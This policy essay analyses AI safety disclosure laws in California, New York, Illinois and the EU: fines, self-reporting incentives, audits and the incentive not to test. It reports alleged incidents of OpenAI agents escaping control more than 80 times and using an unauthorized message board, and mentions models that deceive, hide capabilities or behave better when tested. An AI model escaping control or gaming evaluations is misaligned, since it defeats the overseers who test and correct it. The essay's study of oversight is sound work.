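A frontier developer that breaks California's disclosure law faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of delaying a major release. Because the duty to disclose depends mostly on what a company knows, a developer may have nothing to report if it never runs a test, but may break the law if it runs the test and hides a bad result. A disclosure law can therefore discourage the testing that overseers rely on.

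### Fines and who can seek them

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines for four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. New York's *Section 1427* (2026) has the same list. Illinois adds failing to hire the required auditor, according to National Law Review. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act also covers refusing the Commission's requests for information or model access, and giving the Commission misleading information.

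| | Maximum fine | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through the courts |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, through the courts |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, through the courts |
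| EU, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The state fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so. Private citizens cannot seek the fines, so if an attorney general decides not to bring a case, nobody else can. Illinois has a separate penalty for operating without a current registration, which METR puts at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

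Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York passed its law with maximums of $10 million and $30 million and then reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, Morrison Foerster reports.

A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million every minute and a half. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times California's. California's limit applies to each violation, so a developer that missed four quarterly summaries could owe up to $4 million, still a minor expense for Alphabet. In the compliance condition, then, most of the loss that deters a developer in the US has to come from something other than these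 fines.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public as of early December 2026. New York and Illinois cannot impose fines under their laws until January. The European Commission has been able to impose fines for four months but does not appear to have done so.

The most serious case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53's penalty section. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about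 how safely it tested its models, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

The last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53's rule on frameworks, but the older laws offer stronger remedies. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a much larger total, but the order and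 the loss of profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

The suit is partly a dispute about disclosure. OpenAI told Bonta's office about the 80 or so losses of control, which are not confirmed cyberattacks. The state complains that the company then refused to give details and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it would keep sharing information with the state. No court has ruled on any of this. A subpoena can demand far more than SB 53's short incident report, but officials can send one only after they learn of something to investigate.

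In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had also used its existing powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

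### Promises that the developer writes itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but lets the developer rewrite it without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes a developer for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it or never making it, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. The developer can also protect itself by using ambiguous wording.

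Vague wording in a company's framework helps the company in two ways. It makes a breach harder to prove, because the state must first prove what the framework required. If the state also accuses the company of falsely claiming to comply, vague wording makes it easier for the company to use the exemption that legislators added for reasonable statements made in good faith.

A complaint in February 2026 showed how this could work. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for a model at that level and that OpenAI had released it without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving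 people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

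The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or fine appears to have followed.

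OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied that threshold's safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its own experts to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. That conclusion may have been right. But when a safeguard becomes compulsory only once a company finds a dangerous ability, the company benefits from not having a good test for it. A framework could avoid this by requiring the safeguard unless the company can show that the ability is absent.

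OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by changing the passage before the release. SB 53 would then have given it up to 30 days to publish the new wording, by which time customers would have been using the model for weeks. A rule that companies must publish any weakened commitment some time before relying on it would close this gap.

KQED reports that in 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. One would expect this if making promises binding made companies more cautious about them, but it's weak evidence that SB 53 was the cause. A company is unlikely to drop such an important commitment just to avoid a $1 million fine. It is more likely to fear having to pause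 while its competitors continue.

### When reporting a violation pays

A developer that discovers it has broken a rule can report itself or stay silent. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let F be the fine if the authorities discover the violation themselves, q the chance that they do, and r the fine if the company reports it. A company that cares only about money will report if

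r ≤ q × F

A company that faces a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection can expect to pay $200,000 on average if it stays silent. It will report if the fine after reporting is no more than that. If the fine is $1 million whether the company reports or is caught, reporting leaves it $800,000 worse off on average.

Kaplow and Shavell show that a discount for reporting need not weaken deterrence. If the fine after a report is $200,000, and a company that doesn't report also expects to lose $200,000 on average, the discount doesn't change the expected penalty for breaking the rule. The government saves the cost of investigating companies that report, and companies that dislike risk can avoid the chance of a large fine.

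Under SB 53, failing to report an incident can be a second violation. Suppose a reportable incident reveals that a developer broke its framework. If the developer reports the incident, it could owe $1 million for the breach. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it could owe $2 million, half of it for the missing report. At a 20% chance of detection, silence costs $400,000 on average, less than the $1 million the developer could owe if it reports. Reporting would cost no more than silence if the chance of detection were at least 50%, or if it stayed at 20% and the state sought no more than $400,000 from developers that report. The Attorney General can consider severity when seeking a fine, but the law does not guarantee a lower fine for developers that report.

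A company that reports also has to consider publicity and lawsuits. When Bonta announced his case, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure OpenAI had given him during an investigation. That report was not purely voluntary, but another developer might still conclude that it is safer not to count its incidents.

Developers have often disclosed escapes by their AI agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The theory predicts disclosure after outside discovery, because once an outsider has found an incident, q is close to 1 and the company no longer gains anything by staying silent. OpenAI has since promised, in a disclosure framework published on 16 September, to lean towards transparency even when it is unsure whether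 an incident is significant.

### Which claims to audit

An overseer can make silence and false statements riskier by auditing more, but audits cost money. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, ask how to divide them. In their model, a large number of applicants make claims about themselves, and more favourable claims earn larger benefits. An audit always exposes a lie, and the liar pays a penalty. The expected gain from a lie is therefore the benefit minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. To keep that gain down to some level u, the overseer audits each claim with probability

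p = (benefit − u) / penalty

Claims that earn less than u need no audits at all, because nobody would lie to make them.

Suppose a developer can report its model's risk as high, medium or low. A report of "high" is worth $1 million to the developer, "medium" $4 million and "low" $6 million, and the penalty for lying is $10 million. To make sure that a developer with a high-risk model gains nothing by lying, the overseer should audit just over 30% of "medium" reports, just over 50% of "low" reports and none of the "high" ones. If the penalty doubled, half as many audits would be enough. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the overseer.

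If the overseer's budget in this example were too small to audit more than 20% of all reports, every developer might claim low risk, and the overseer would do best to spend the whole budget auditing those claims.

The model was designed for settings such as welfare benefits and loans, where an agency faces thousands of applicants. Frontier developers are few enough that an overseer can audit all of them, as Illinois plans to do every year. But each developer makes many claims, and the model gives the overseer reason to concentrate on those that release the developer from an expensive duty. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy was one of these, because without that statement the company would have needed the extra safeguards.

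The results also assume that the penalty for a lie is at least as large as the benefit. US state fines can easily be smaller than the benefit, in which case a developer gains by lying even if the overseer audits every claim.

### The incentive not to know

These models assume that the developer knows the truth and decides whether to reveal it, but a developer can also decide not to find out. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined this choice in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), in which a seller can test a product before selling it and buyers cannot see whether the seller has done so.

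Suppose the test is free and disclosure is voluntary. Buyers who hear nothing will suspect that the seller tested the product and got a bad result. The seller can dispel that suspicion only by testing and publishing, so it does both. Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, and buyers trust sellers to obey it. Buyers who hear nothing will then conclude that the seller did not test. The seller can avoid testing without arousing suspicion, and buyers may end up with less information than they had before the law.

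The result depends on tests being cheap and the seller obeying the law, but it identifies a real danger in disclosure laws. Voluntary disclosure works because people distrust silence, as explained in the unravelling argument, and a law that makes silence look innocent removes the pressure created by that distrust.

Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) considers tests that cost money. A seller that can hide bad results has a strong reason to test, because it can still gain from good ones. A duty to disclose weakens that reason. Shavell points out that less testing does not always harm society, since some tests only help sellers get a better price. When information makes a product more useful to the buyer, the seller can still recover the cost of finding it through a higher price. That possibility is much less reassuring for catastrophic risks, because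 most of the people a test would protect are not customers and so do not pay the developer for their safety.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell apply the same reasoning to dangerous products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). For any given amount of information, consumers are better off if companies have to disclose it. But companies gather more information when they may keep bad news private, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The two systems are equivalent if companies are strictly liable, meaning they pay for all the harm their products cause even if they were careful. An AI developer could not pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability would not fully solve the problem.

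A duty to disclose bad test results can give a developer a strong incentive not to test. Suppose a developer would gain $300 million from releasing a model and can legally release it untested. A test has a 20% chance of giving a bad result, which the company would have to disclose, and the resulting delay would cost $50 million. Testing therefore costs the company an expected $10 million (0.2 × $50 million), plus the price of the test. A good result gains the company nothing, because it could have released the model anyway.

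If the law bars the release of untested models, the choice reverses:

| | Developer tests | Developer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Law allows untested releases | $290 million | $300 million |
| Law bars untested releases | $290 million | $0 |

The developer is $10 million better off without the test under the first law, but $290 million better off with it under the second. A fine for failing to test could also make testing the better choice, but it would have to exceed $10 million. A $1 million fine would not change the decision even if the state imposed it every time.

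Developers have other reasons to test. In this example, testing pays even without any law if releasing a bad model would cost the company itself more than $50 million in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. Losses that large are less likely when the people at risk are not its customers. Staff may also want to know whether their work is dangerous, whatever the effect on profits. There appears to be no public evidence that frontier developers have tested less since SB 53 took effect.

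The state laws fall between the two rows of the table. METR reads Illinois's law as requiring a developer to carry out the assessments in its framework, because the developer has to publish the results. A developer therefore cannot skip a test it has promised, but it can leave the test out of its framework. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum requirements, a company gains by skipping them or doing them less rigorously. The EU comes closer to barring untested releases, because a developer has to justify a model's remaining risks to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

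### Warnings that nobody writes down

A company's staff may know about a danger without recording it. If an engineer emails a manager that a test environment is insecure, the manager is more likely to fix it, but the email could later help an attorney general prove that the company knew. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and internal warnings would be among the best evidence that it acted knowingly. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. These allegations are unproven, but they give lawyers at every developer a reason to advise staff to raise concerns by phone, or through the legal department, where attorney-client privilege may keep the messages out of court.

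This advice can make the company less safe as well as harder to investigate. Before the Hugging Face breach, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were using an unauthorized message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage did not. Warnings are less likely to reach the right people if nobody writes them down.

Laws that require companies to keep documents do not solve this, because they do not create records of conversations. According to METR, the EU's Code requires developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

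A law could instead require developers to make a record at fixed points. Before each release, for example, a senior manager might have to sign a memo listing the tests the company considered, which of them it ran, and any objections from staff. A missing memo would be an easy violation to prove. Because every developer would have to write one, a memo that mentioned doubts would also be less damaging than a stray email that did. Clinical trial registers similarly record each trial before anyone knows its result.

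### Making it cheaper to test and report

Minimum testing duties are the most direct remedy, but they have to specify how thorough the testing must be. In the example above, a developer barred from releasing an untested model would prefer a test that detected only half of all bad models, because it would reduce the chance of a bad result from 20% to 10% and the expected cost of delay from $10 million to $5 million. A rule should therefore set the number of runs, the access testers get and the kinds of danger they look for, and an agency should be able to update it as models change. The rule should also apply before a developer uses a model extensively inside the company, since a ban on releasing untested models doesn't cover the months before release.

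Regular reporting reduces the cost of a bad result. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument by METR and others that periodic reporting avoids the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. If a developer learned about a problem three months early, it might fix it while other work continued, for perhaps $10 million instead of $50 million. The expected cost of testing would then fall from $10 million to $2 million. But a quarterly report can arrive after the release it should have informed. A sensible compromise would be to require full assessments every quarter and a short update before each release, covering only what had changed.

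A lower penalty for prompt reports would address the problem that Kaplow and Shavell describe. California could restore the $10 million maximum for violations a company conceals and keep the $1 million maximum for those it reports. If the chance of detection were 0.2, the expected fine for concealment would be up to $2 million, so even a company facing the full $1 million for a reported violation would do better to come forward. The discount should not be so large that companies routinely break the rules and report themselves. The right discount is hard to set because nobody knows the true chance of detection.

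A discount or the anonymized reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would give a company little reason to look for problems it has not found, so both work best alongside a duty to test.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a more ambitious approach, in which unsafe providers choose to stay out of the market. Each provider pays an entry fee, and the regulator then caps its earnings based on how its model performs on tests. Suppose the fee is $10 million, and a provider may earn $100 million if its model passes and nothing if it fails. An unsafe provider with a 5% chance of passing expects to earn $5 million, which does not cover the fee, so it stays out. A safe provider with an 80% chance expects to earn $80 million, so it enters. The regulator only has to keep an unsafe model's chance of passing at or below 10%, the fee divided by the maximum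 earnings, and does not need to prove that any particular model is unsafe.

By the main theorem, a scheme of this kind can keep out every unsafe provider without losing any safe ones if and only if the set of failing test distributions is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any mixture of two failing models also fails.

Many sensible rules do not meet the second condition. Suppose a model fails if it gives harmful answers to 10% or more of biology questions, or to 10% or more of hacking questions. Model A gives them to 16% of the biology questions and none of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each question to A or B at random has a rate of 8% on both subjects and passes, although it has improved neither model. Someone who wants a harmful answer about biology can ask again until the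 question reaches model A.

Incentives alone cannot keep out two models, A and B, that each fail a regulator's rule while admitting a provider that meets the rule by using both equally. That provider expects to earn the average of what A and B would earn separately. If neither would earn enough to cover the entry fee, the mixture won't either, so the regulator can't admit the mixture without also admitting at least one of the failing models. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists with several requirements will typically have this problem, even if each requirement would work separately.

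A regulator can avoid this problem by failing every mixture of failing models, but this would exclude some providers that meet the checklist. The regulator could also set one limit for the average of the two rates, say 7%. This would satisfy the theorem, but a model that gave harmful answers to 13% of biology questions and none of the hacking questions would pass.

The theorem shows what a well-designed scheme could achieve, but no current AI disclosure law resembles such a scheme. The experiments used simulations and a small image classifier, not frontier models. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also undermine the scheme, because the regulator sees only the model's answers. In the basic theoretical setup, providers know how their own models will perform, so they can work out whether the fee is worth paying. But a developer that has avoided testing might pay the fee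 because it does not know that its model is unsafe.

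## Measured effects of mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law can produce more documents, make readers' beliefs more accurate, or change what companies do. In older industries, researchers have compared conduct before and after a law took effect and sometimes found modest improvements. They have also found organizations that improved their published figures by avoiding difficult cases, and others that ignored the law. Most of the evidence from AI concerns documents and a little concerns beliefs, but none yet shows that a mandate changed a developer's conduct.

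### Mines and emissions

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. Companies that own US mines and file reports with the SEC must list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must file a separate notice within four business days. This information was already public, since the Mine Safety and Health Administration had published each mine's record on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site.

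*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies subject to the rule with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the rule. Afterwards, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% in the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

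The disaster might have made these mines more careful without any new rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state as a disaster fell by 18% to 80% in the second year after it. But a disaster could explain the result only if it affected the two groups differently. Christensen and colleagues tested for such a difference using a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found that the two groups responded to it in the same way.

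Investors' reactions seem to partly explain the improvement. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% after it filed an imminent-danger notice, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Both reactions were weaker when a citation appeared only on the agency's website.

Studies of mandatory greenhouse gas disclosure have found effects of a similar size. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to other European companies, with no significant change in their gross margins. Here too, much of the information was already public, because the EU publishes emissions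 for each site covered by its carbon market.

In the United States, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of industrial facilities to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the data. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% after the data became public. His evidence suggests that facilities used the data to compare themselves with similar sites. A plant manager who learns that a competitor emits much less has a reason to find out how, even without pressure from investors or regulators.

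These are real changes in conduct, and disclosure laws are rarely credited with more. The mine study and the British study may understate the potential effect of disclosure, because both measured what happened when information people could already find was publicized. A law that reveals something new could have a larger effect. However, mining companies also faced regular inspections and fines, so the studies do not show how well disclosure works without them.

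### Better figures without better conduct

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. Surgeons could lower their published rates by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients.

A surgeon who operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying each and 10 with a 10% risk each has an expected death rate of 1.9%. Turning away the ten sicker patients lowers the rate to 1%, although the surgeon is no more skilled and those patients go without the operation. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of illness that the adjustment misses.

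In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states that published report cards on heart surgery with those elsewhere. They looked at everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, so patients whom surgeons turned away stayed in the data. After publication, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

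Later research on the same policy was more favourable. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance from the report cards as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. Like Tomar's result, this suggests that disclosure can work by informing the people who disclose.

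Companies can also move a problem somewhere they do not have to report it. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied power plants under the US greenhouse-gas reporting programme. Plants in the programme cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7% relative to plants outside it, but companies that owned both kinds shifted some emissions to the plants that did not report. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping its riskiest model for internal use, for which the state laws require a confidential summary but no public model report.

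Even the best-known success of disclosure has not held up. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that this had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, and writers on disclosure have cited the result ever since. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway.

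The restaurant case shows that improvements after an AI law passes may not be due to the law. Legislators tend to act after something has gone badly wrong, and bad years are often followed by better ones even without a new law.

### Duties that many ignore

Organizations do not always comply with disclosure laws. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and had done so on time for 41%. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018.

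The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration had not imposed any. It issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. Commercial sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because drug companies employ staff to deal with regulators and expect to need the agency's approval again.

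DeVito and his co-authors could count the missing results because sponsors have to register a trial when it begins. AI has no equivalent register, so nobody could count a developer's unreported evaluations in the same way.

AI developers may also have a financial reason not to comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines training-data laws such as California's AB 2013. An accurate description of the data could expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims that cost much more than the penalty for not disclosing, so breaking the disclosure law may be the rational choice. According to the paper, enforcing disclosure can also take staff away from pursuing worse conduct. The same financial incentive applies to safety reporting when an honest incident report would help someone sue.

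### Whether readers can use what they receive

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandatory disclosure laws usually fail, whatever the subject. Their main examples are documents that most people have signed without reading, such as mortgage papers, medical consent forms and the terms of online services. A mandate works only if legislators choose the right information, companies convey it properly, and readers notice, understand and use it, and each of these steps is hard. A single form can contain more than anyone can absorb, and even short forms become a burden when people receive hundreds of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure appeals to legislators because it requires little of them, so it can take the place of rules that would work better.

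Fung, Graham and Weil had offered a more hopeful account four years earlier in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agree that many transparency policies fail but think that one can predict which will succeed. Information has to reach people when they are making a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide. The company then has to notice that they are deciding differently, and respond. The mine-safety rule meets these conditions fairly well. Investors already read financial reports, the safety record appeared in them, and managers could watch the share price. (Los Angeles's restaurant grades were among the book's leading successes, so its list of successes needs revising even if its theory does not.)

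Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about readers concerns ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice. It has much less force for AI overseers, who have few reports to read and can employ specialists to read them. It still has some force, because even the specialists who investigated the Hugging Face breach had more transcripts than they could read.

Expertise does not help much with the other steps. According to the state, California's legal definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, so nobody had to file a report for experts to read. Companies can also write vague reports for experts. In Fung, Graham and Weil's terms, AI disclosure is weakest after the specialist has understood the report, because a state agency that cannot stop a release has no decision that the information could improve.

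California offers some evidence for the claim that disclosure displaces stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that offered transparency instead of the regulatory control in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. But his September 2026 order revived some of SB 1047's ideas, so although the disclosure law may have delayed stronger rules, it has not stopped the state from considering them.

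In the experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary users respond to information about AI systems. They simulated what economists call a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons.

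Each system had one score for accuracy and another for data quality, which affected how well the system would perform on new cases. Six groups of participants faced a low, medium or high share of lemons and saw either no scores or only the accuracy score. A seventh group faced a high share and saw both scores.

Participants who saw no scores used AI too little when lemons (low-quality AI systems) were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Those who saw the accuracy score avoided lemons much more often. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market. It came entirely from choosing better systems, as participants did not delegate more of their decisions to AI.

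Participants who saw both scores also avoided the lemons but underused the good systems. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues favour simple disclosures over complete ones, noting that people with one score and few lemons did as well as people with both scores and many lemons. Because both the number of scores and the number of lemons differed, that comparison does not show that the second score was useless. How well people used a single score is better evidence for simple disclosures.

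The experiment is good evidence that even partial disclosure can improve beliefs and choices. It does not show how developers would respond, because the experimenters fixed the quality of every system in advance. The scores were also accurate and easy to compare, but real model reports are often neither.

### What developers publish

Major AI companies' average score for public disclosure fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies fell into three groups, which averaged about 75, 35 and 15, and that IBM scored highest.

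Part of the fall comes from a change in the test. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original questions, adding new ones about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which the new entrants cannot explain. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritize it, with little sign of industry-wide incentives.

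The index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it shows how developers behaved mostly without a mandate. It also measures only documents, so a company earns points for disclosing a practice even if the practice is bad. The index can itself lead companies to publish more, since in 2024 developers supplied information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not made public before.

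*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same month, focused more closely on safety. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

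| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow most from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave no role to internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most reserved the right to decide later about major steps such as pausing development.

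Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, but a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and a young industry was bound to do badly against standards from nuclear power. Even so, an overseer can check whether a company has kept its promises only if they are specific enough, and few of the promises in these frameworks were.

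Frameworks also change, and readers may not notice. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could still find of the same 12 companies' frameworks. He traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes, the company did not explain what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it did not mention the change at all. Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to explain what had changed and in which direction for 70% of weakenings, against 52% of strengthenings.

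Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Nobody else coded the entries independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the basic finding, which readers can check by comparing the old and new texts if they still have the old one. In nine cases, companies replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label without marking it as new.

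The study shows how a law could produce more documents but leave readers with less accurate beliefs. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but the company can explain why it made the change without listing what it removed. Zhu proposes that companies also list every change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main safety policy. In the one revision where Zhu checked the markings in full, they showed all five material changes among 61 commitments. The company's written summary alone would have left two of the five unclear. California should require companies to publish marked-up versions, which would cost them almost nothing.

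### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has led AI developers to publish new compliance documents. Zhu describes a new Frontier Compliance Framework from Anthropic, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to log changes and justify them within 30 days, closely following the wording of the law. Anthropic published a list of changes but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework. Crowell & Moring describe it as voluntary but designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

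There is less evidence that these documents made anyone's beliefs more accurate. The best evidence is probably the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the Midas Project needed both OpenAI's framework and its model report to make its complaint. But the public learned only that the framework's wording was ambiguous, not whether the release was safe.

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach from announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI. CalMatters reports that Newsom's September order responded to this and similar incidents, and to public alarm after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California's recommendations, which followed in November, would have the state set baseline standards instead of leaving that to companies, and would require independent testing during training, development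 and deployment. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

Here disclosure led to better rules, the slowest way it can change conduct, in only a few months. But SB 53 did not compel the disclosures that mattered most. The law's supporters can reasonably reply that its confidential filings may have informed officials, and that the first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Nobody outside government can yet say how many reports there were or what officials learned from them.

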